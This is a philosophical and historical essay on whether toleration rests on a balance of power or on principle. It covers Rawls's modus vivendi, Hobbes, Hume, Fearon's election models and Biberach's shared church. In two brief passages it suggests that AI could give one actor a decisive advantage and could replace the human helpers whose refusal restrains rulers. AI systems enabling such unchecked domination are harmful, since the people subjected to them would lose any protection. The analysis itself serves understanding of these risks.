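# Toleration as a truce between equals or as a value in itself

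## What toleration is, and two accounts of why it lasts

Toleration is the deliberate choice not to suppress a belief or practice one objects to, when one could at least try. People practise it towards their neighbours, churches towards other churches, and states towards minorities and foreign regimes. It became a central idea in European political thought after the sixteenth-century Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants who thought each other's faith false had to find a way to live in the same countries. There are two main accounts of why toleration lasts. One is that neither side can safely crush the other, so both settle for a truce. The other is that people come to value toleration in itself, and would leave their rivals alone even if they could crush them. Both accounts predict peace while power is balanced, but their predictions differ when one side becomes much stronger. The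 question therefore matters for artificial intelligence, which might give one state or company a lead that nobody else could match.

Biberach, a town in what is now southern Germany, shows the puzzle on a small scale. It joined the Reformation in 1531, and life became unpleasant for the Catholics who stayed. A collection of documents for schools, the Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte's *Unruhige Zeiten* ("Troubled Times"), includes the complaint of a priest who walked to a shrine in the next village every Saturday for more than thirty years. Field hands jeered at him on the way, and one turned his backside to him. Then the Catholic emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Protestant princes and towns that included Biberach. In 1548 he brought back the Mass and replaced the guildsmen on the town council with Catholic patricians. When Protestant princes rose against him in 1552,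 the town's Protestants hoped to get their council back, but the emperor insisted on keeping the patricians. The two sides reached a compromise in which the council would stay Catholic and tolerate the Protestant church.

By about 1600, Protestants outnumbered Catholics nine to one in Biberach, but Catholics governed the town, and both used the same parish church. After the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, they used it at set hours. The Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte's *Miteinander, Nebeneinander oder Gegeneinander?* ("Together, Side by Side or Against Each Other?") gives the start of the timetable: Catholics from five to six in the morning, Protestants from six to eight, Catholics from eight to eleven, and Protestants from eleven to noon. The two parishes still share the building, and their joint visitors' guide, *Stadtpfarrkirche St. Martin*, dates the arrangement to 1548. The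 Shared Churches Project's *How do people of different religions live together in peace?* puts the number of such churches in Europe at nearly 1,000 at its height.

It isn't clear which side in Biberach was stronger. The Catholics were backed by the council and the emperor, while nine-tenths of the townspeople were Protestant. Each could have made a serious attempt to get rid of the other, so their restraint needs explaining.

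### The parts of toleration

The German philosopher Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, breaks the concept into three components. There has to be an objection: the tolerator thinks the belief or practice wrong or bad. There has to be a reason for restraint that outweighs the objection in the circumstances without removing it. And there has to be a limit, a point past which the reasons for stepping in win after all. Between what a person agrees with and what she will not stand for, then, lies a middle region of things she thinks wrong and puts up with. (Some philosophers find it paradoxical that it could be right to put up with a wrong, a puzzle that belongs with the moral arguments for restraint.)

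Religious objection was common in Biberach. As late as the eighteenth century, a Capuchin friar would use the shared pulpit on the evening of Palm Sunday to abuse the Lutherans until after ten. A local painter recalled that the more harshly the friar attacked them, the more butter, lard and eggs the country people gave his monastery, and that they sometimes gave a calf.

The political theorist Glen Newey illustrates the limit in *Toleration in Political Conflict* with the example of liberals who want the law to tolerate differences of religion, but not human sacrifice. Nobody's toleration covers everything, so drawing a line somewhere does not make someone intolerant.

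Forst adds that the objection and the reason for restraint can be of different kinds. A council may object to Lutheran worship on religious grounds but leave it alone because suppressing it could cause an expensive riot. The definition requires some reason for restraint but does not specify what it must be.

Without an objection there is only indifference or approval, not toleration. Newey points out that when people call the Dutch tolerant, as they often do, they usually mean that the Dutch readily accept other people's differences, not that they are holding back strong disapproval. He accepts this usage but finds it puzzling, and asks whether anyone could be said to tolerate his clavicle. The distinction affects what counts as evidence that toleration lasts under strain. If Catholics and Protestants live in peace today because hardly anyone still minds the other church, their peace is little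 evidence of that.

Writers disagree about how much power a tolerator needs. Newey says the tolerator has the power to stop or punish the thing and decides not to use it. Forst agrees that someone who has no choice is merely enduring, but he thinks a powerless minority can still be tolerant if it believes it would not suppress others even if it could. The phrase "could at least try" falls between these views. It includes a group that could start a fight but might well lose it. Both churches in Biberach were in that position, as parties to a truce usually are.

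They also disagree about which reasons count. In the encyclopedia entry *Toleration*, Cohen (2013) requires a principled reason, so a person who holds back out of laziness or fear is not tolerating. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it would exclude any truce between frightened enemies and so settle by definition much of what one wants to find out. The wider sense, which allows fear as one possible reason, leaves the motive open to investigation.

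### Permission and respect

Forst also sorts toleration by the relation between the parties. Under the permission conception, an authority or a majority lets a minority live by its own beliefs, provided the minority accepts its inferior position. The minority usually has to keep its differences private and give up any claim to equal public standing. His example is the Edict of Nantes of 1598, in which the French crown gave Protestants a limited freedom to worship. In a later essay, *Between Domination and Justice*, he observes that the authority here controls all three components. It decides what is objectionable, why to put up with it, and where the limit lies. The minority depends on the ruler's protection. Goethe had this arrangement in mind when he wrote that "to tolerate means to insult."

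Under the respect conception, citizens who disagree deeply about how to live still recognise one another as moral and political equals. They think the basic rules of their common life should be acceptable to everyone and should not favour one community's way of living. Nobody is in a position to grant anybody else permission. People who accept this conception can still disagree about what it requires. On one version, religious differences should stay in private life, and French officials took this position when they kept headscarves out of state schools. On another version, a rule that looks neutral may suit some faiths better than others, and equal respect then requires exceptions.

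In the respect conception, the parties are equal in standing, even if they are unequal in strength. A majority of nine-tenths can take this attitude towards the remaining tenth if it regards itself as bound by terms that the tenth could accept too. In the permission conception, Forst says, a ruler may grant permission because toleration is the easiest way to keep order, or because the ruler thinks it wrong to force people out of their deepest beliefs. The contrast between the two conceptions therefore describes the terms on which the weaker party lives, but does not explain why the stronger party keeps to them.

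Forst also describes what he calls coexistence, in which groups of roughly equal power tolerate each other because each sees this as the best available way to pursue its own interests. Such a settlement is usually called a modus vivendi, and John Rawls's analysis of it is the best known.

### A treaty or a shared principle

Rawls was an American political philosopher who wanted to know how a democracy could hold together when its citizens will never agree on religion or the meaning of life. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, explains a modus vivendi by comparing it to a treaty between two states whose aims put them at odds. Sensible negotiators look for an equilibrium, in which neither state would gain by breaking the terms and both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty because doing so serves its national interest, which includes a reputation for honouring treaties.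 But each is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if conditions change. Rawls thinks a society whose peace rests on a convergence of interests is in the same position, and he calls its unity "only apparent". Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, a critical study of Rawls, explains that toleration in such a society results from an inconclusive distribution of power, in which no party is strong enough to suppress the rest.

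An overlapping consensus is an agreement on principles of justice that each side affirms on moral grounds drawn from its own outlook. Rawls's model case has three groups. The first belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to a principle of toleration. The second holds a general liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no wider doctrine behind its politics but thinks that the political values of a just democracy normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three reach the same principles from different premises. They agree on a moral idea and hold it for moral reasons, whereas the parties to a modus vivendi agree only to comply with certain arrangements.

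Rawls therefore distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi by asking whether the agreement would survive a change in the distribution of power. If one of the groups grew until it dominated the society, it would still support an overlapping consensus, because its reasons for doing so never depended on its being weak. But if the agreement were a modus vivendi, the group would no longer have its reasons for supporting it.

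Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants are his example of failure. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so they could accept toleration only as a modus vivendi, and whichever faith became dominant would drop it. Newey illustrates this attitude by retelling a story of Voltaire's. A Protestant borough in Silesia asks the King of Prussia for permission to kill everyone in the nearby Catholic village. The king asks whether he should let the Catholics cut Protestant throats if they made the same request. The Protestants reply that the case is quite different, since they are the true Church.

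Biberach went through a version of the test in 1628, when Catholic victories in the Thirty Years' War forced the town's Protestants to leave the parish church and worship in a small chapel on the market square. They returned only after Swedish armies beat the Catholic forces. This looks like what Rawls predicts of a modus vivendi, but the evidence is not perfectly clean, because the Protestants could still worship in the chapel. The Catholics may have had scruples about banning Protestant worship entirely, or they may have been wary of provoking the nine-tenths of the town who were Protestant.

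A group can act on moral principle and still fail the test. Rawls doubts that utilitarians, who judge institutions by total or average welfare, can be relied on to pass it, since suppressing a few people's liberties might raise the total. To pass, a group needs a principle that protects the other side even when that side is weak. Rawls also assumes that the groups keep their views while their power changes. If gaining power changes what a group believes, an agreement that was once a real overlapping consensus may still break down.

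(Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could develop into something deeper over time, which is a separate claim and a disputed one.)

### What peace under a balance of power can show

Real motives are usually more mixed than those in these two models. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, notes that many theorists after Rawls say a modus vivendi can rest on culture, norms and personal values as well as on interest. Keeping Rawls's narrow sense of the term, in which a modus vivendi rests only on self-interest, is useful because we can then ask how much of a given peace rests on self-interest and how much on something else.

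The dealings between Biberach's churches are hard to sort in this way. When lightning burned out the church tower in 1584, citizens of both faiths gave money to rebuild it. A Protestant goldsmith made the vessel in which Catholics carried the consecrated host through the streets. The Protestants had resisted the pope's reformed calendar, but they accepted it in 1604 on the ground that two calendars ten days apart were bad for the town's business. These acts can be read as neighbourliness or as commerce, and most likely there was some of each.

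A little arithmetic shows why peaceful behaviour under a balance cannot separate the motives. Suppose that one side would gain *g*, by its own lights, from suppressing its rival. Suppose that it expects to lose *c* through resistance and retaliation if it tries, and that it gives a weight *v* to the rival's freedom for its own sake, which is the intrinsic value it places on toleration. Then it holds back when

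*v* + *c* > *g*.

An observer who sees it holding back can tell that the sum is larger than *g*, but not how much each part contributes to it. The table uses invented numbers, with *g* set at 10.

| Weight on the rival's freedom (*v*) | Balance of power (*c* = 12) | Rival weakened (*c* = 3) | No serious risk (*c* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds back | suppresses | suppresses |
| 4 | holds back | suppresses | suppresses |
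| 8 | holds back | holds back | suppresses |
| 15 | holds back | holds back | holds back |

All four actors look the same in the balance-of-power column. Asking them about their motives would not help much, since an actor with no principles has good reason to claim some. The actor at 4 cares about its rival's freedom but still suppresses the rival once the danger drops, so a broken truce does not prove that the concern was fake. The actor at 8 passes a moderate version of Rawls's test but fails a severe one.

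The sum is crude. People who regard restraint as a duty do not trade it off in this way, and for them *v* is better read as a refusal to do the calculation. The sum also leaves out selfish reasons unrelated to fear, which might outlast the danger. Biberach's Protestants, for example, did not want to lose business over a calendar.

The last column covers a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder can impose its will on all others without serious risk. This is the extreme form of Rawls's test because ordinary dominance nearly always leaves some risk. A dominant church may face a revolt, lose the next war, or find that the people it has put out of the building have friends abroad. The Catholics who had the upper hand in Biberach in 1628 lost it to a Swedish army within a few years, and a prudent winner who foresaw that might have behaved better than he wished to. The holder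 of a decisive advantage has no serious threat of this kind to fear, so any restraint has to come from its values or from some use it still has for the people it could crush. It is also hard to learn from this test directly, because by the time the weaker side sees the result, it can no longer do much about it. The evidence has to come from smaller shifts of power, after which the stronger side still had something to fear.

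## How the fear of retaliation can hold toleration in place

The simplest explanation of restraint is that the other side can hit back. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe. He wrote that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

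Hobbes thought that this equality leads to conflict, because each person can hope to get what he wants, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each also knows that the other may attack, so the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", mastering as many others as possible before they do the same. Fear of retaliation produces peace only when each side can count on the other to keep it. Hobbes therefore made his rule of peace conditional: a person should be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself, provided that they are willing to do the same, since someone who disarms alone makes himself prey. Promises do not solve the problem, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and people keep their word for fear of what would follow if they broke it.

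Hobbes thought that among individuals, a common power has to supply that fear. Kings have no common power above them, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He added that this is less miserable than it sounds, because their subjects can keep working behind the forts.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his moral *Enquiry* of 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us, or to make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. For Hume, the rules of justice exist because keeping them is useful to society, and breaking them with such creatures would cause no inconvenience. "Our permission is the only tenure,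 by which they hold their possessions", he wrote. This is Forst's permission conception in its purest form, since the ruler here does not even need to keep order. *Hume on Resentment*, an essay on the passage, infers from it that true society includes only rough equals, whose interests help to shape the conventions that duties of justice come from.

The creatures could still rely on gentleness, but Hume's own examples make it look like weak protection. He says that their great superiority over the Indians tempted Europeans in America to imagine that the Indians were like these creatures. The Europeans threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", so they abandoned gentleness too. A stronger party acts on the advantage it believes it has, and the word "imagine" is important here because American Indians could and did resist.

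Hume also gives the example of women. He says that men have the physical strength to keep women in slavery if they stand together, but that women can commonly break up the men's "confederacy" and gain a share of the rights of society. He credits women's charm and social skill, an explanation typical of his time. More generally, a group that would lose a straight fight may still be safe if the stronger side cannot stay united against it.

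### When an attack is worth the risk

A small model can show how much power a rival needs for its threat to work. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that leaving a rival alone is worth 1 a year to some actor, for ever. The actor could try to suppress the rival instead. The attempt costs *c* once and succeeds with probability *p*. After a success, each year is worth *v* to the actor. After a failure, each year is worth 0, because the rival takes its revenge. (In the earlier sum, *v* stood for the weight an actor gives to its rival's freedom. Here it is the yearly value of a world in which the rival is out of the way.) The actor counts next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's, those of the year after at *d*², and so on. A steady 1 a year is then worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total, and a successful suppression is worth *v*/(1 − *d*). A selfish actor tolerates its rival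 when

1/(1 − *d*) ≥ *pv*/(1 − *d*) − *c*,

which simplifies to

*p* ≤ (1 + *c*(1 − *d*)) / *v*.

If *d* = 0.9, *c* = 2 and *v* = 1.5, tolerating is worth 10 and the threshold chance of success is 0.8. An actor with a 70% chance expects 8.5 from attacking, so it leaves its rival alone, while one with a 90% chance expects 11.5 and attacks.

Most of the deterrence in this example comes from the risk of failing rather than the cost of trying. Removing the cost lowers the threshold only from 0.8 to 0.67. The cost also matters less the more patient the actor is, because it bears the cost once but enjoys the prize for ever. With *d* at 0.99 and the cost still at 2, the threshold is 0.68. Patience therefore makes suppression more attractive here, whereas in repeated dealings it usually discourages cheating, because a cheat gains once and then loses all the later benefits of cooperation.

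A truce holds only if each side's chance of winning is below its threshold for fighting. Suppose that the rival places the same values on the outcomes, and that whichever side starts the fight, the first actor wins with probability *p* and the rival with probability 1 − *p*. With the numbers above, both hold back as long as *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. A truce between equals can therefore hold even when one side is much more likely to win than the other.

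But the range depends heavily on what is at stake. If each side regards a country free of the other's heresy as worth 3 a year, both thresholds fall to 0.4. One side or the other always has at least an even chance of winning, so one of them will attack whatever the balance of power. In this example the truce becomes impossible once *v* is above 2.4. An advantage in striking first also narrows the range. If attacking first adds 0.2 to a side's chances, both hold back only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6, and if it adds 0.3, they hold back only when they are exactly equal. This is Hobbes's problem of anticipation. His point about trust also applies, since tolerating a rival is worth 1 a year only while the rival is expected to go on tolerating too.

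A decisive advantage means that *p* is 1 and *c* is 0. The condition for tolerating then becomes *v* ≤ 1, so the actor tolerates its rival only if a world without that rival would be no better for the actor than the current one.

An actor that values toleration in itself has a lower *v*. If success would be worth 1.5 a year to a purely selfish actor, it would be worth 1.2 to an actor that counts the rival's loss of freedom as a loss of 0.3 a year, and 0.9 to one that counts it as a loss of 0.6.

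| Weight on the rival's freedom, per year | Resulting *v* | Attacks if an attempt costs 2 | Attacks if an attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | when *p* is above 0.80 | when *p* is above 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | never | when *p* is above 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | never | never |

The actor in the middle row won't attack at any odds while an attempt lowers its payoff by 2, but it will once attacking is safe and carries no such loss.

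A low *v* does not prove that an actor has principles, either. A ruler who relies on a minority's taxes loses revenue by suppressing it, and that loss also lowers *v*.

### Elections as a way of taking turns

The model treats the two sides as separate powers, but rivals in a democracy share one government and take turns running it. The winners of an election control the police, yet they leave alone a party whose programme they think is wrong, and the losers accept being governed by people they object to. No outside authority makes them do so, so political scientists ask when democracy is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps to it out of self-interest.

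The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that democracy can survive in this way even if nobody is committed to it for its own sake. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, restates the argument as a model with two parties, the rich and the poor. Holding office for one term is worth 1. The parties can hold an election every term, or one of them can try to seize power for good, but fighting destroys a share *a* of everything there is to win. Call a party's chance of winning a fight *f*. It then accepts elections if its chance of winning at the polls is at least

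(1 − *a*) × *f*.

Suppose that fighting destroys 30% of the prize. If the parties are evenly matched, each will accept elections as long as it has at least a 35% chance of winning them. If the rich control the army and would win nine fights in ten, they need a 63% chance of winning elections, while the poor will accept 7%. A country where the rich have the army and the poor have most of the votes therefore gives the rich a reason to fight. For elections to last, each party's chance of winning them has to be fairly close to its chance of winning a fight, though the gap can be wider when fighting destroys more of the prize.

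This mechanism depends on groups taking turns in power. If people vote by religion and the smaller church never wins, elections give it nothing, and by the formula it accepts them only if it would have no chance in a fight. One remedy is to limit what the winners may do. Przeworski thought that stable democratic institutions make even losing more attractive than a future without democracy.

The model can be extended to a permanent minority. Suppose constitutional limits guarantee the minority a fixed share of the prize in every term. If the majority would win four fights in five, and fighting still destroys 30% of the prize, the minority will settle for any share above 0.14, and the majority will accept the minority having any share below 0.44. If the majority is certain to win, the minority has to accept whatever it gets, and the majority will concede at most 0.3, the damage it avoids by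 not fighting. If victory is certain and does no damage, a selfish majority concedes nothing, and the minority is in the position of Hume's creatures.

Fearon objects to Przeworski's account on the grounds that if elections only share out power according to each side's strength, a coin toss would work just as well, and an agreed division of the spoils would work better. Something else must explain why people bother to vote. His own explanation starts from the problem of controlling a ruler.

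### Citizens who have to act together

When one merchant cheats another, the victim can go to court or take his business elsewhere. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, point out that neither remedy works well against a ruler, who runs the courts and whose subjects mostly cannot leave. But the subjects can threaten to rebel together. A ruler is usually stronger than any one group of citizens but may be weaker than all of them combined.

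The political scientist Barry Weingast treats this as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). In his game, as Fearon describes it, a ruler can violate the rights of one of two groups, both, or neither. Each group then decides whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and a challenge works only if both groups join in. If each group expects the other to do nothing, neither acts and the ruler does as he likes. But a ruler leaves both groups alone when each expects the other to act, because an attack on either would lead both to challenge him.

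A group might defend another group it dislikes because otherwise that group will not help when its own rights are violated. It may even oppose a violation that would benefit it. The two groups only have to agree on what counts as a violation and that both will resist one; they do not need to share any values. Catholics could defend Protestants' rights on these terms while still considering them heretics.

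Both outcomes are stable, however, and people stuck in the bad one cannot escape it by acting alone. In Fearon's version, which has many citizens, a ruler can take all the state's revenue for one term and then lose office, or share it and stay. If the ruler's discount factor is 0.9, a united public can make him give away nine-tenths of the revenue. Patience encourages restraint here but encouraged suppression in the threshold model, because a ruler who breaks this bargain can still be thrown out, whereas an actor that has suppressed its rival keeps the prize for good.

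The citizens also need to know when to act. If each of them sees only how the ruler has treated him, and small protests go unnoticed, the threat of rebellion fails. The only peaceful outcome left in Fearon's model is one in which the ruler keeps everything. Elections help because everybody can see whether one was held on the day it was due, and the count then shows how many others are dissatisfied. Clear terms can help a religious truce in a similar way. With a timetable like Biberach's, a Protestant who found Mass still going on at half past six knew that the Catholics had overrun, and so did everyone waiting with him.

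Gradual change is harder to resist. Fearon describes elected rulers who ban one opponent, put pressure on one newspaper and pad the vote in a few places, without ever taking a step large enough to bring people into the streets. Outside observers may help by making such steps visible. Fearon cites a study by Hyde of the 2003 presidential election in Armenia, where observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random. The incumbent's vote in the first round was almost 6% lower on average at the stations they visited. This is good evidence that observers reduce cheating at polling stations, but much weaker evidence that they would restrain a ruler who is ready to do without elections.

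Basu lists the four conditions that Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, give for a stable democratic pact. The pact has to establish rights and procedures that limit the state. Citizens have to think they are better off under it than without it. They have to be willing to defend all of it, including the parts that benefit only other people, against leaders who break it. And they have to coordinate, so that each can expect the rest to join in. The limits on the state help prevent rebellion as well as oppression, because people who feel threatened by a government will often support unconstitutional action against it (Law & Liberty, *The Stability of Constitutions*).

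Leeson and Suarez apply a similar list to Magna Carta, the charter of liberties that English barons forced on King John in 1215. It failed within three months. The barons were holding London, and their terms allowed a court of twenty-five barons to seize the king's property if he broke his word. John preferred to risk another war. The 1225 version, which his son Henry III granted in return for money to defend his lands in France, left out the court and lasted. On Leeson and Suarez's reading, the threat of rebellion restrains a ruler only if keeping the bargain leaves him something worth having. They apply the theory to a single case whose outcome they already knew, and they admit that other forces were at work, so the case illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

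A footnote in the same article is more directly about toleration. In 1201 John had confirmed a charter that gave England's Jews the right to hold land from the king and to move freely about the kingdom. Edward I broke it in 1290 by expelling them. Leeson and Suarez explain that the charter benefited only one small group, so nobody else had a reason to rebel on that group's behalf. The barons' power to refuse taxes restrained the king in other matters, but here they used it to demand the expulsion in exchange for agreeing to a new tax.

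Fearon's model allows for the same pattern. If a ruler can survive with the backing of a few organised groups, those groups may do well while everyone else gets nothing. He compares this to dictatorships that rest on the army and the large landowners. A ruler's need for helpers therefore protects the helpers first, and protects other people only if the helpers think they might be next or object for reasons of their own.

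The early United States shows that a balance can last for decades while excluding people it harms. Mittal and Weingast judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* explains the exception by a "balance rule" between North and South, which gave the South a veto over national policy. Attacks on slavery could not succeed while the veto lasted, so most Northerners did not think them worth pursuing. The compromises of 1820 and 1850 extended the balance to new territories. An attempt to extend it again in 1861 failed, and the Civil War followed. For Northerners who thought slavery wrong, the arrangement was a modus vivendi in the narrow sense. Enslaved people had no veto, and the truce between North and South left them in slavery.

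Arrangements of this kind often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted from 1789 to 2005 at only sixteen years. A country can replace its constitution peacefully, so the figure overstates how often a truce between rivals breaks down. Still, it suggests that the four conditions are hard to sustain.

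### Why a democracy is not a treaty

Basu uses the work on self-enforcing democracy to argue against Rawls's comparison with a treaty between rival states. A state's strength rises and falls for reasons outside the treaty, so the old terms may no longer suit a state that has become stronger. In a democracy, the power to govern comes from the agreement itself, which also sets out how a party loses that power. Every party accepts the terms expecting to spend some years in office and some out, so winning an election gives it no new reason to reject them.

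A government that is tempted to break the rules needs organised support to do it because, as Przeworski put it, isolated individuals do not shake social orders. But its supporters have their own reasons for wanting the rules to survive.

Basu thinks that Rawls also underrated how cooperative self-interest can be. She borrows the political theorist Danielle Allen's distinction between people who pursue their interests in a "rivalrous" way, ignoring the effects on others, and people who do so in an "equitable" way, giving high priority to keeping the relationship going. Equitable people know that others will stay in the relationship only while it benefits them too. As citizens, they compromise, accept decisions they dislike and stand up for their opponents' rights. Their behaviour can look much like that of people who act on principles of justice, though Basu accepts that their motives differ.

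I find no good answer to this on Rawls's side as far as ordinary changes of government go.

This argument explains why parties that dislike each other can keep handing over office for generations. But part of it is true by definition, because a self-enforcing democracy is one in which every important group has reason to comply, whoever is in office. Basu says in a note that her subject is democracy already in equilibrium, which leaves open whether a particular democracy is in that condition and will stay in it. She grants that unforeseen events can change what the pact is worth to people, and says the result then depends on how citizens expect one another to respond.

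Rawls was also worried about more than election results. In his example, one group grows until it dominates society. The constitution does not hand out power that comes from numbers, wealth and weapons, and cannot take it back after four years, so in this respect a growing group does resemble a growing state. Basu's argument still has some force here, because a dominant group normally depends on a great many soldiers and officials to carry out its orders and taxpayers to fund them. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Nearly all rulers so far have depended on others in this way, so the protection is considerable, although the expulsion of 1290 shows that these people may be willing to help.

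Fear of retaliation does not restrain a party with a permanent lead that does not depend on helpers. Such a party has no need to defend its opponents' rights as insurance against being in opposition one day, because it never will be. The other citizens could not deter it by coordinating, since they would lose even if they all acted together. Equitable self-interest would not protect them either, because it depends on wanting others to stay in the relationship, and their cooperation would have become worthless to the party. Rulers have so far needed human helpers, but AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken that limit on their power.

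The holder of such a lead might still doubt that it is as safe as it looks, since Hobbes's secret plot is hard to rule out completely. The more holders stand to gain from suppression, the more doubt it takes to deter them. In the threshold model with no penalty for the attempt itself, an actor for whom suppression is worth 1.5 a year holds back only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of failure. If suppression is worth 1.05 a year, a chance of about one in twenty is enough.

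## Why religious toleration spread in Europe: exhaustion, conviction or stronger states

Historians and economists have offered four main explanations for the spread of toleration in Europe after the Reformation, and only one of them depends on a stalemate between rival churches. If toleration rested only on fear of retaliation, it should have spread where those churches had similar strength and disappeared where one pulled ahead, but the historical record does not fit this pattern neatly.

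### Fighting until nobody could go on

The British historian Herbert Butterfield gave the stalemate explanation in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), an attack on historians who credited Protestantism with religious liberty. He argued that Luther, Calvin and the popes all believed that society should rest on one true religion and should suppress heresy. When two such churches had to share a country, the result was disaster, and rulers looked for any arrangement that would make life bearable. Catherine de' Medici, the queen mother of France, was willing to tolerate Protestants as an anomaly. The Politiques, a French party that put the survival of the state above religious unity, still regarded persecution as the ideal but would not carry it as far as massacre. Toleration in these years was often "an attempt to reach a modus vivendi until the healing of the church".

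Butterfield thought toleration began as a political necessity and later became a religious ideal. Protestants split into more and more sects, which could not go on persecuting one another while the papacy threatened them all, although most Protestants took much longer to tolerate Catholics. He also thought toleration emerged as people became more indifferent to religion. The historian Henry Kamen, quoted in *The travail of tolerance* (2009), likewise held that toleration in Protestant countries tended to grow as dogmatic belief declined. Toleration requires an objection to what is tolerated, so if they are right, part of what looks like its spread was people ceasing to object to other beliefs.

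France had eight religious wars between 1562 and 1598. Liberty magazine's *The Emergence of Toleration* counts nine royal edicts that made concessions to the Protestants, eight of which ended a war. Exhaustion would produce roughly this pattern, with each side stopping when it could not go on and starting again when it had recovered. But the crown issued the first edict in January 1562, before war had exhausted anyone, and that edict helped to provoke the first war. Exhaustion can also explain only why a war ends, so something else has to explain why the next generation does not start another.

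Later writers often dated the exhaustion to the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648, when neither side had managed to impose its faith. In *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom*, the economic historian Mark Koyama (2021) thinks this date is wrong. He puts the most intense religious violence in the 1520s and 1530s in Germany, between the 1530s and 1550s in England, and between the 1540s and 1570s in France. Religious conflict also continued into the eighteenth century. These dates are a problem for the version of the theory that relies on the Thirty Years' War, but less of a problem for Butterfield's 1931 account, since most of the rulers he discusses lived through the worst of the violence or came soon after it.

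Exhaustion also cannot explain the toleration of groups that never had an army. No military stalemate forced anyone to tolerate the Jews of Frankfurt or the French Protestant refugees whom Prussia took in after 1685, yet both groups lived for long periods in relative peace.

### Arguing for religions one thinks false

In *How the Idea of Religious Toleration Came to the West* (2003), the American historian Perez Zagorin credits ideas for the spread of toleration. His hero is Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar who protested after Calvin's Geneva executed Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553. Zagorin traces a line of writers from Castellio through the Dutch Republic and revolutionary England to John Locke and Pierre Bayle at the end of the seventeenth century. In a review, the historian John Coffey summarizes Zagorin's main thesis as the claim that toleration became stable in the West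 because people widely accepted these writers' reasons for it.

Koyama and his fellow economic historian Noel Johnson ask why similar arguments had failed before. In *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity* (2019), they cite the Roman senator Symmachus, who wrote in the fourth century that no single road could lead to so great a mystery as the truth, and Paulus Vladimiri, who told the Council of Constance in the 1410s that Christian and pagan nations could live in peace. Zagorin offers a partial answer. He thinks a theory of toleration in Christian Europe has to protect heretics, and Vladimiri was defending pagans. But Castellio did defend heretics, and he too had little effect on the governments of his day.

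Another difficulty is that persecuted people have an obvious interest in toleration. Koyama says that during the Reformation only the weaker side called for it. Coffey's own research, however, deals with people who asked for more toleration than they themselves needed. In *Puritanism and Liberty Revisited* (1998), he accepts that most Puritans wanted a godly society, not a pluralistic one, but argues that historians have overlooked a zealous minority who made a forceful case for toleration during the English Revolution of the 1640s. Roger Williams, one of the most radical, wanted liberty for Catholics, Jews, Muslims and pagans, as well as Protestant heretics.

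A Puritan who asked for his own sect's freedom may only have wanted to be left alone. If he also asked for freedom for Catholics, that is fairly good evidence that he sincerely believed in toleration, because it brought him no protection and made his cause less popular. Most English Protestants thought Catholics were dangerous.

The radicals' arguments did not depend on who was strong, either. John Goodwin, a London minister, reasoned that magistrates get their power from the people. In a state of nature, nobody has the right to coerce anyone else in religion, so the people had no such power to hand over. He concluded that a Christian magistrate has no more authority over religion than a pagan one.

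Coffey adds that many of these radicals expected Christ's kingdom to arrive soon. Some of them may have been looking forward to religious unity within a few years rather than to living permanently with people they thought wrong. They were also arguing mostly from outside the government, so we cannot tell from their pamphlets how they would have used secure power.

It is harder to show that such arguments changed policy. Coffey finds Zagorin's thesis plausible but says that explaining what great writers said does not show how they transformed attitudes or events. That would require studying who read them and what their readers did. Coffey's *Persecution and Toleration* presents the seventeenth century as the turning point in England, after which a good Christian society also had to be tolerant. The law changed more slowly. Johnson and Koyama point out in *The Fitful March of Religious Liberty*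 (2019), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, that Parliament's Toleration Act of 1689 offered less than the Catholic king James II had been prepared to give in 1687. James stood to gain from being generous because his own church was a small minority in England.

Conviction best explains the spread of toleration in England and the Dutch Republic between about 1640 and 1700, where the debate was liveliest. It explains less in Catholic Europe, which gets little coverage in Zagorin's book after the 1560s, and it cannot by itself explain why English Catholics could not sit in Parliament until 1829.

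### Neighbours without a theory

Benjamin Kaplan, a historian of the Netherlands, studied what ordinary people did rather than what thinkers wrote. According to History News Network's *Benjamin J. Kaplan*, his book *Divided by Faith* (2007) begins with how communal early modern religion was. People thought of their town as a small version of the whole body of Christianity and believed that God's anger at it could bring flood or famine, so they saw a heretic next door as a danger to everybody. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1781 that a neighbour who believed in twenty gods or none did him no injury, but most Europeans a century earlier would have found this unthinkable.

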